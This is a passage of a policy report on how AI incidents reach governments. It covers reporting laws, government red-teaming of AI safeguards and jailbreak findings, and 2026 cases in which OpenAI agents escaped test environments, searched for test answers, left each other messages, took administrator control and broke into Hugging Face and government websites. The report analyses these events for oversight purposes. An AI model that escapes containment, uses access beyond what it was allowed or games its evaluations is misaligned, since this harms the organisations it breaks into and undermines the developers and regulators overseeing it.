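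California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer may then comply with state law by following the federal standard. If CAISSI wrote suitable guidance that named itself as the recipient, either state could accept reports to CAISSI as compliance, though developers would still have to send New York a copy at the same time. Neither state is known to have designated a federal standard yet.

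### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a special category for roughly the most capable models on the European market, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 55(1)(c), a company that provides one must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, about any serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), treats this duty as separate from the Article 73 duty, which concerns high-risk AI systems.

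The act requires these reports "without undue delay", and a code of practice sets deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company that follows it is complying with the act. A company that doesn't sign still has to report, and must show in some other way that it has met this duty.

In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, the deadline depends on the harm:

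- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Unlike the American laws, the code covers stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt. Oddly, the deadline for a death is twice as long as the one for a cyberattack, probably because the deadlines were copied from Article 73, which, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* sets out, has the same periods of two, ten and fifteen days.

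The first report covers seven points, including the victim, the chain of events as far as the company knows it, and the company's recommendations to the authorities. These recommendations are the closest any of these regimes comes to a request for help. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Signatories also recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reassure company lawyers a little. The AI Office must keep reports confidential under Article 78 of the act. As adopted in 2024, the act allows the Commission to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, this is a far greater threat than any penalty in California or New York. The AI Office's power to enforce the rules began in August 2026 for new models and begins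 in August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The code provides for reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities in the EU. The experts who led the drafting urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions, but the reporting rules do not require it to contact the UK or US government.

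### Washington and London

No US federal law appears to specifically require developers to report AI incidents. The 2023 executive order that President Trump repealed had placed requirements on developers, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump's June 2026 order imposes no new mandatory regulations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The unpublished framework that followed from it might call for notice of incidents, but only from companies that chose to join.

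More general federal laws may still apply, as the October 2026 practices for AI incidents assume. These duties depend on the kind of company and breach, and may fall on the victim rather than the developer. For instance, an American hospital must report a breach of patients' records to the federal health department.

Britain appears to have no specific reporting duty either. The chairs of the EU code's drafting group said in 2025 that UK AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce". British data protection law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data, but the duty falls on the organisation that controls the data, and the report goes to the data protection regulator.

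The White House accord of September 2026 does not fill the gap. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while Microsoft, which has testing agreements with both governments, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that covers the hospital case almost exactly. But in the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, a company's internal team and its outside auditor report to a committee of its own board, and none of those clauses commits the company to telling the government.

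### An agent in a hospital's network

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 a large developer learns that one of its agents has left a test environment and entered the network of a hospital in New York State. The company does business in California and New York, follows the EU code, and sells the model in Europe. Measure 9.3 of the code, which sets the reporting deadlines, does not specify where the victim must be, so a careful company would assume that an American hospital counts.

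The table shows who must receive a report, and by when, in three versions of the case, using a simple count of days. In all three, the company knows the relevant facts by 9 a.m., and the agent has not deceived its developer in the way that would make the incident reportable even without an injury.

| Regime | Nobody hurt | A patient injured, danger over | A patient injured, others in imminent danger |
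|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no report due | Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday 16 February | Police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 February; probably also the Office of Emergency Services by 16 February |
| New York | Probably no report due | DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February | Police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 February; DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February |
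| EU code | AI Office by Saturday 6 February | AI Office by Saturday 6 February | AI Office by Saturday 6 February, or by Wednesday 3 February if the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible |
| US federal AI law | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| UK AI law | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| White House accord | No promise to notify government | No promise to notify government | No promise to notify government |

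If nobody is hurt by the intrusion in New York, the developer owes its first report to an authority in Brussels, and may have until Saturday to send it. If patients are in danger, the developer can satisfy the 24-hour rule by calling the local police, who could send officers to the hospital but probably could not tell anyone how to stop the agent. None of the three sets of reporting rules in the table requires the developer to warn the hospital, although its staff could disconnect machines and check on patients within minutes.

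CAISSI is also missing from the table. It might hear about the incident from California or New York, if officials there chose to forward a report, or from the company. But the October practices put voluntarily telling CAISSI after the legal duties, so a company that took this order literally might not contact CAISSI until Thursday or later. UK AISI would depend on a voluntary call from the company or CAISSI.

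The only sign of the testing relationship that the laws require is a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, which a large developer must publish before or when it releases the model. An official at DIGIT who looked up that summary on Thursday might find that CAISSI had tested the model, and could then call the institute. This would not work for an unreleased model, which is more likely to escape from a test environment.

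### What the law leaves to the agreements

The duties to report make it more likely that a government will be told about an incident. However, the shortest fixed deadline is 24 hours, and an AI agent in a hospital could do most of its damage in the first hour. The offices that receive the formal reports also have no stated duty to act within a set time. The California and New York offices must review what developers send them, but neither state's statute sets a deadline for the review.

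A testing agreement could provide a channel for those first hours. The reporting sections of the two state laws don't prevent a company from calling CAISI on Monday morning, before it knows whether the incident meets the legal definition. But the call would not have the same protection as the formal report. California and New York exempt reports made to their own offices from their public records laws, and they cannot exempt records that a federal institute holds. The company would have to rely on federal secrecy rules and any confidentiality terms in its testing agreement.

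A badly worded testing agreement could even hinder incident reporting. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement is a binding contract and forbids the company to disclose what CAISI found, a lawyer could argue that the company must leave those findings out of its report to California. An explicit exception for incident reports would prevent this, but only the parties know whether their agreements have one.

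## What routine testing shows about the working relationship

Neither the published agreements nor the reporting laws put a company in touch with its evaluators in the first hours of an incident, but the two sides already talk for other reasons. The best account of this contact comes from the summer of 2025, when CAISI and UK AISI searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. CAISI told OpenAI about one serious problem, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. That seems to be the only published response time from this work, and it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would have responded on a weekend.

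### What the companies showed the evaluators

Both companies described the work on 12 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had been testing the company's models for more than a year when, in July, the two sides tried something new. CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf, by deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system was built, and CAISI later attacked the released version.

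From May 2025, UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of its models, continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off parts of its defences and built special configurations so that the evaluators could examine one part at a time.

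Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both bodies. They tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. These classifiers are filters that detect and block attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Anthropic supplied models with full safeguards, with none, and with levels in between. It also shared the design of the safeguards, the filters' scores and a record of known weaknesses. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

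An evaluator who had worked with this material would need little explanation if the same system failed a month later. This is good evidence that the fourth requirement, a recipient who understands and believes the message, is met. Evaluators' experience would help even if a model's weights were stolen, because a thief may be able to remove its safeguards, and evaluators have already measured what some models can do without them. They know less about a company's internal networks, where an intrusion could begin.

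The institutes can also compare rival companies' models. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Today reported that on the institute's hardest set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that these were the only two models to have completed a long simulated attack on a company network, which had no active defences. If either model escaped its developer's control, UK AISI could tell a minister how it compared with the other.

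The evaluators also know how to interpret their results. Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but the AI Security Institute explained that the model had got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. An official who read only the score might wrongly reassure a power company.

The third requirement is confidentiality. Companies would be unlikely to have shared so much for so long if they expected the institutes to leak it. UK AISI was still working on its own security on 1 October 2026, when it published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations "and the work that remains". Some months earlier, an AI agent had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's routine tests.

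### From finding to fix

CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI wrote that the attacks were "immediately reported" to it and that it fixed them within one business day. It did not say when the report was made, who sent it, who received it, or how it was sent. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts and gives no times of its own. The one-day figure therefore comes from OpenAI alone, though NIST would probably not have referred readers to the post if it had thought the account badly wrong.

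One business day is fast for a software repair, but it can span a weekend. If CAISI had reported the flaws on a Friday evening, OpenAI could have taken until Monday evening to fix them, and an attacker who had found the same flaws would have had the weekend to exploit them. OpenAI may well have had engineers on call who would have started at once, but its post doesn't mention any.

CAISI may also have lost time before it sent the report. Its team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then changed its mind after further analysis. OpenAI did not say how long this took or whether CAISI had mentioned the flaws in the meantime. Evaluators have good reason to check a result before they report it to a company, but here people were already using the product. A crisis channel would need a rule that lets evaluators send a finding they only partly understand and correct it later.

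Neither post gives times for the other findings. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI sorted them, then repaired some of the products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its filters. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, redesigned its safeguards after one discovery, and was still using another to make improvements when it published its account. The redesign probably took weeks. In an emergency, a company would first need a temporary measure, such as switching off the affected feature, but neither post describes one.

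A company can act faster when it has to. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and how Anthropic disabled both for everyone within hours. The order was a response to the finding of what was later called a narrow jailbreak, a way round a model's safety rules. Anthropic acted this quickly because it was under a legal order, which CAISI and UK AISI can't issue.

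The GPT-5.5 case shows a different gap, in governments' ability to check a company's fix. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI had been unable to properly test whether the final version worked. This may be tolerable for a routine weakness, because OpenAI also monitors users and bans accounts. But if a company told a government that it had shut down a runaway agent, officials would want to check the claim before telling hospitals or banks to relax their precautions. Nothing in the 2025 arrangements or the GPT-5.5 case shows that they could.

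Such findings are also common. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged in December 2025 that every system UK AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way, although the time needed to find a universal bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. A company that receives such reports regularly may handle the next one as routine, so evaluators would need an agreed way to mark a finding as urgent.

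### Weekly meetings and daily conversation

OpenAI and UK AISI held ad hoc meetings about once a week from May to August 2025, and the company's technical teams worked directly with the evaluators on specific problems. Anthropic described "daily communication channels" with its government partners "during critical phases", but didn't define those phases. Either routine is frequent enough for an engineer and an evaluator to get to know each other well. But neither company mentions contact outside working hours or says whether the same few people handled all the communication. If they did, contact could be interrupted when one of them was on holiday.

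UK AISI makes the strongest claim about contact. In a September 2026 letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, its director Henry de Zoete wrote that "AISI is in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quoted the letter. Neither Anthropic nor any other company appears to have confirmed the claim publicly. De Zoete was explaining why Anthropic had not let the institute test Mythos 5.1, so he had a reason to stress how close the relationship was. He may have meant that the institute speaks to Anthropic every day, or only that it speaks to at least one company every working day. Anthropic's account from 2025 makes the first reading plausible for busy periods.

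Contact between a company and government evaluators is probably most frequent before and after a release. OpenAI described its work with UK AISI as continuous and not tied to any one launch, but the weekly meetings it reported took place during a period that included two launches. An agent could escape during training in a quiet month, when the evaluators are busy with another company's model.

Parliament had much more trouble getting an answer. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked in July to meet UK AISI and had waited almost two months for a response. The date the institute offered fell in a parliamentary recess. A night-shift engineer who has never met an evaluator may have no better way to reach the institute than the committee had, although a meeting request is not an emergency and evaluators surely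 answer OpenAI faster than they answer a select committee.

### How many tests, and how long before release

NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, or about two a month since CAISI's predecessor signed the first agreements in August 2024. It did not publish a list or say how many of the evaluations took place before a release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a total of more than 30 advanced systems evaluated over two years. The totals can't be compared directly, because NIST counted evaluations and UK AISI counted systems, and an institute may evaluate one system several times.

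Either way, staff on both sides have often worked together to hand over a model and discuss the results. This helps slightly to meet the sixth requirement, a practised route, but both sides plan these exchanges in advance, so they don't test whether an unexpected message would get through.

It is harder to find out how long the institutes have with a model before its release. The table lists the public information on five OpenAI releases that UK AISI worked on.

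| Model | Release | UK AISI's work before release | Time before release | Findings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Safeguards against biological misuse | About two months | September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Safeguards against biological misuse | About three months | September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Hacking ability and safeguards | Not published | April 2026 |
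| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Pre-release testing, scope not published | Not published | September and December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Hacking ability, on a pre-release version | Not published | December 2026 |

UK AISI spent the two and three months on OpenAI's safeguards as they developed, so it may have had the finished models for much less time. It may have tested GPT-6 Astra very close to release. In early September 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI had tested the model "only last week", before the public had access to it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister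 says* gives no dates for the tests.

The only test period the US government has stated publicly is the "up to 30 days" in executive order 14409, which Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) summarises. This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could offer three days and still fit the description.

A warning becomes urgent when release is close, even if the danger is not new. Evaluators who find a serious problem two months before release can raise it at the next weekly meeting, but if they find it two days before, they have to reach somebody who can delay the release. The dates on which UK AISI publishes its findings don't show how close to release OpenAI learned of them, because UK AISI may have told the company weeks earlier.

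### From evaluators to ministers and security agencies

UK AISI's findings do reach the top of the British government. On 15 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were learning to do work that only skilled criminals could do before. The government's announcement of the letter cited UK AISI's recent analysis of Mythos (WiredGov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026), so ministers could use the institute's results within days or weeks.

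A second case involved the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. UK AISI spent five months with the NCSC building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

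The institute published the results on 1 December. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the institute had shared them with the Prime Minister before his 30 November statement on AI. Alongside the results, the NCSC told organisations to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to take old systems offline.

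This is evidence that Britain meets the fifth requirement, a recipient who can act on a message or pass it on. The people who test models there can reach the Prime Minister, and they have colleagues in an intelligence agency who understand the results. But the NCSC had helped design the test and was presumably waiting for the outcome. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards than the tested version, two weeks before the results came out. The public accounts don't show whether the Prime Minister or the NCSC heard anything before that release, when a warning could have changed it.

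There is less evidence for the United States. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, so some findings presumably reach those agencies without a formal message. There is no public example of CAISI passing a finding to another agency in which each step is dated.

### Bad news from the company's side

In the published cases, evaluators reported faults in the companies' products at the companies' invitation. No company had to report an accident of its own, so these cases are weak evidence that the second requirement, a sender permitted or obliged to speak, is met.

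In the 2025 work, Anthropic came closest to such a report when it showed evaluators the weaknesses it already knew about. This suggests that the company will admit faults to a government in private, at least when doing so helps the evaluators and does the company little harm. Many of those weaknesses were in safeguards that Anthropic was still building, and it could choose when to share them, which an engineer who discovers that an agent has broken into a hospital's systems can't do.

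## Who was told, and when, in the incidents of 2026

In the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents had done, and no published account describes a testing institute relaying the first warning. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and then told Hugging Face the same day. When an agent broke into an Australian government website, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and at least another 29 to tell anyone in the government. A crisis channel might have shortened the 29-day delay, but it could not have helped OpenAI notice the break-in sooner.

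### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards off. The agents escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet and searched for the answers to their tests. This led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

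OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal system, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board that the other team had seen in May. A line to the government would not have helped at this stage, because the people who might have used it did not know they had anything to report.

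OpenAI did promptly report a flaw that the agents had exploited. It told the supplier of the affected software on 6 July, a day after its responders found the intrusion. Companies routinely report flaws to software suppliers, so OpenAI's engineers presumably knew whom to contact and what to say. There was no such routine for telling a government that an AI system had escaped.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who said Hugging Face called the FBI before hearing from OpenAI. As far as is known, then, the government first heard about the incident from the victim, which could not yet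 say whose agents were involved.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of those logins because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

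The response on Sunday 19 July is better evidence than anything from routine testing that OpenAI has staff working on Sundays, but it doesn't show that an official who needed to reach them that day could have found their number.

The server name matters because a government could have used it. For four days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. It is not clear when Hugging Face found the name. If it had the name by 16 July and gave it to the FBI, an official with a contact at OpenAI could have asked the company to check. By then the break-in was over, but the agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. An earlier question might have prevented that. The published testing agreements have no procedure for a government to ask a company such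 a question.

### What Washington heard

OpenAI's contacts with the US government are much harder to date than its contacts with Hugging Face. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) did not mention any notice to a government. In its technical report, OpenAI credits the initial response to its own staff, outside lawyers, security consultants, independent researchers and the affected companies, but not to any government body.

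A spokesperson told the press that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities and had been transparent with them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An unnamed person said the company had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach. If so, contact probably began around 20 July, when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. That would be fast, but the claim rests on one anonymous source.

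A White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). The date and source of the briefing are not known, so Kratsios may have heard from OpenAI, from another agency, or from an aide who had read the announcement. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the Office of the National Cyber Director had not replied by publication.

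Congress seems to have learned about the incident mostly from the news. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity were still asking the company for the basic facts. Their letter requesting a briefing, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, relied on OpenAI's public posts and press reports for its account of the break-in. The two lawmakers oversee federal cybersecurity, though a congressional subcommittee is not the obvious recipient for an urgent warning.

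There appears to be no public account of OpenAI telling CAISI in July, despite their two years of work together. CAISI could be among the "other government authorities" that OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned, or an OpenAI engineer may have informally called a CAISI evaluator.

UK AISI had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. In its public announcement, OpenAI cited that evaluation as evidence that such models could keep up long and complicated hacking operations, but did not mention whether anyone had called the institute about the incident.

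However, GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part than a research prototype, which caused most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. An evaluator who knew GPT-5.6 Sol could have made a reasonable guess about the prototype, since the two were comparable in scale. Even so, the case weakens the argument that evaluators will understand an urgent message about a model because they have already tested it.

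It is also unclear whether the law required OpenAI to tell anyone. The Institute for Law & AI has asked whether the break-in triggered mandatory reporting. No injury is known to have resulted, so under California's definition the answer probably depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into the agency's Medicare statistics site and retrieved public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in California, the date given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

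OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only because it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. These messages are the most detailed public record of how a warning from an AI company passed through a government.

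Four weeks later, at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed its warning to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. This was 83 days after the break-in by local dates, or 84 counting from the Californian date. Services Australia's security team found the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during what the agency called a "daily sweep" of the inbox.

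Staff started to check the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, learned of the incident at 5.26 p.m. that day. Services Australia took the site offline at 6 p.m., more than five and a half days after OpenAI sent its email.

Services Australia has a security operations centre with staff on duty day and night, as a crisis channel requires, and its analysts worked through Monday night once they learned of the problem. But OpenAI had written to an inbox that nobody was watching for urgent messages. If OpenAI had had a telephone number for the centre, most of the five-and-a-half-day delay could have been avoided.

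The wording of the email may also have slowed the response. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", then explained that one of its models had run commands on the server without an account or password and had read internal files. Someone who sorts through reports of possible flaws every day could easily have taken the email for another such report. Services Australia first checked whether the flaw was real, and on Tuesday it rated the incident "low" in impact. That rating may have been fair as a measure of stolen data, but the incident was also the first of its kind in Australia, and an official who worked on AI agents would probably have seen that sooner.

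News of the breach then moved up through the government at an ordinary pace. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, briefed advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, on Thursday 17 September. He had planned the briefing as part of a regular catch-up. Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting and got one the next day. On Saturday her staff told the offices of the Prime Minister, his deputy and several other ministers. ASD had contacted OpenAI's Australian team on Wednesday and helped to arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco, but the call was not due until the following Tuesday.

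Meanwhile, the minister's staff worried that OpenAI would make the breach public first. They had read that the company was disclosing six other incidents and planned to publish ready cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within twelve. McDonald wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. This reversed the usual fear, which is that a government will leak what a company reports to it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach himself on 24 September, as Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to Australian AI inquiry days after Medicare breach* noted. A testing agreement could have settled in advance who would speak first, so that the two sides didn't have to negotiate it during the incident.

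### The institute that heard nine days late

OpenAI could have sent its email to Australia's AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026 as part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute instead learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email, apparently from colleagues in government.

That Saturday afternoon, one of Gallagher's staff texted McDonald to ask whether his agency had involved the institute. He replied that it had not, because it had concentrated on verifying the problem, containing it and searching for further damage. He offered to get in touch the following week. The staff member suggested sending the institute some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Officials seem to have thought of the institute as another office to notify, not as a source of help with an unfamiliar kind of intruder. Yet Kate Conroy,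 the institute's general manager, contacted McDonald that weekend, soon after the texts, and could presumably have done so nine days earlier.

The correspondence that Information Age describes does not mention a testing agreement between the Australian institute and OpenAI. If there was one, it did not lead anybody at the company to call the institute. OpenAI's team in Australia could have asked the government whom to contact, and its contacts at the American and British institutes could probably have put it in touch with Australian officials. The emails and texts don't show that OpenAI tried either route before it wrote to the public address.

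### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had not told anyone sooner because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported.

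Both instincts are understandable, and a good channel would allow for them. Engineers who want more facts need permission to send an incomplete warning, and Kwon himself told the committee that it was "better to inform even with partial information". Engineers who look for a technical counterpart need one inside the government who can also reach a minister. A testing institute seems well suited to providing one, and OpenAI's engineers would probably have found it easier to call an evaluator than a minister's office.

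Kwon also accepted that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. A company could say nothing about such a breach and face no immediate consequence, which is the best argument for a duty to notify. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering. The company has a commercial interest in repairing its reputation with that government, but Kwon's reason was plausible: OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary notices, and a law would set clear expectations.

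OpenAI was faster around the end of September, when it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon attributed this to new monitoring that raises an alarm if models use the internet in ways they shouldn't during tests. This is a single case, from the company's own account, but it suggests that much of the delay over Medicare was avoidable.

### The American government's own websites

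The incidents in the United States were a natural test of the relationship with CAISI because one of the victims, the Census Bureau, is also part of the Commerce Department. Conger, Swanson and Kang reported in *OpenAI’s systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that OpenAI's agents interfered with the websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) during the summer. According to researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, the agents tried and failed to hack the Education Department. The agents also took data from the Census Bureau using login details they had found online, and posted public SEC data on a forum. OpenAI said that none of these incidents was a breach, and it was still investigating the Education Department case.

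OpenAI discovered the incidents during its review of past activity and told the agencies only in the weeks before the story appeared in late September. It already knew people through CAISI who could have found the right official at the Census Bureau with an internal call. It is not known whether OpenAI asked them.

The number of notices may itself have become a problem. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had written to dozens of outside organisations on a rolling basis. By Kwon's hearing the total was above 100. Sam Altman admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" and said it was prioritising by severity. OpenAI's severity rating is a reasonable way to order its own staff's work, but the company cannot always judge how much a website matters to the organisation that runs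 it. An institute with a list of all the affected government sites could have told OpenAI that one of them should be among the first notified.

### Detecting and telling

The table gives the dates, all in 2026, for the four sets of OpenAI incidents. "Not known" means no public source appears to give the information.

| Event | Detection | Notice to the victim | Notice to government | Body told | Route used | Public disclosure |
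|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | From Hugging Face by 16 July; from OpenAI, date not known | Law enforcement, reportedly the FBI; White House technology adviser by 23 July | Hugging Face reportedly called the FBI; OpenAI's route not known | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Medicare statistics site, 19 June (18 June in California) | OpenAI by 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, as the victim was a government agency | Services Australia; ASD on 15 September; Prime Minister's office and AI Safety Institute on 19 September | Email to a public address for security tip-offs | 24 September |
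| US Education Department, Commerce Department and SEC, summer | During OpenAI's later review; date not known | In the weeks before late September | Same notice | The affected agencies | Not known | Late September |
| New South Wales government, around late September | Date not known | Within 48 hours | Same notice | New South Wales government | Not known | By 6 October |

In the Hugging Face incident, nearly all of OpenAI's delay was in detection. The company took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise its own agents, then contacted Hugging Face within hours. A telephone line to an institute would not have shortened those nine days unless someone in government had used it to ask OpenAI the right question.

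OpenAI has since tried to speed up detection. Under the plan in its technical report, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the estimate is probably too optimistic, and future agents may behave differently.

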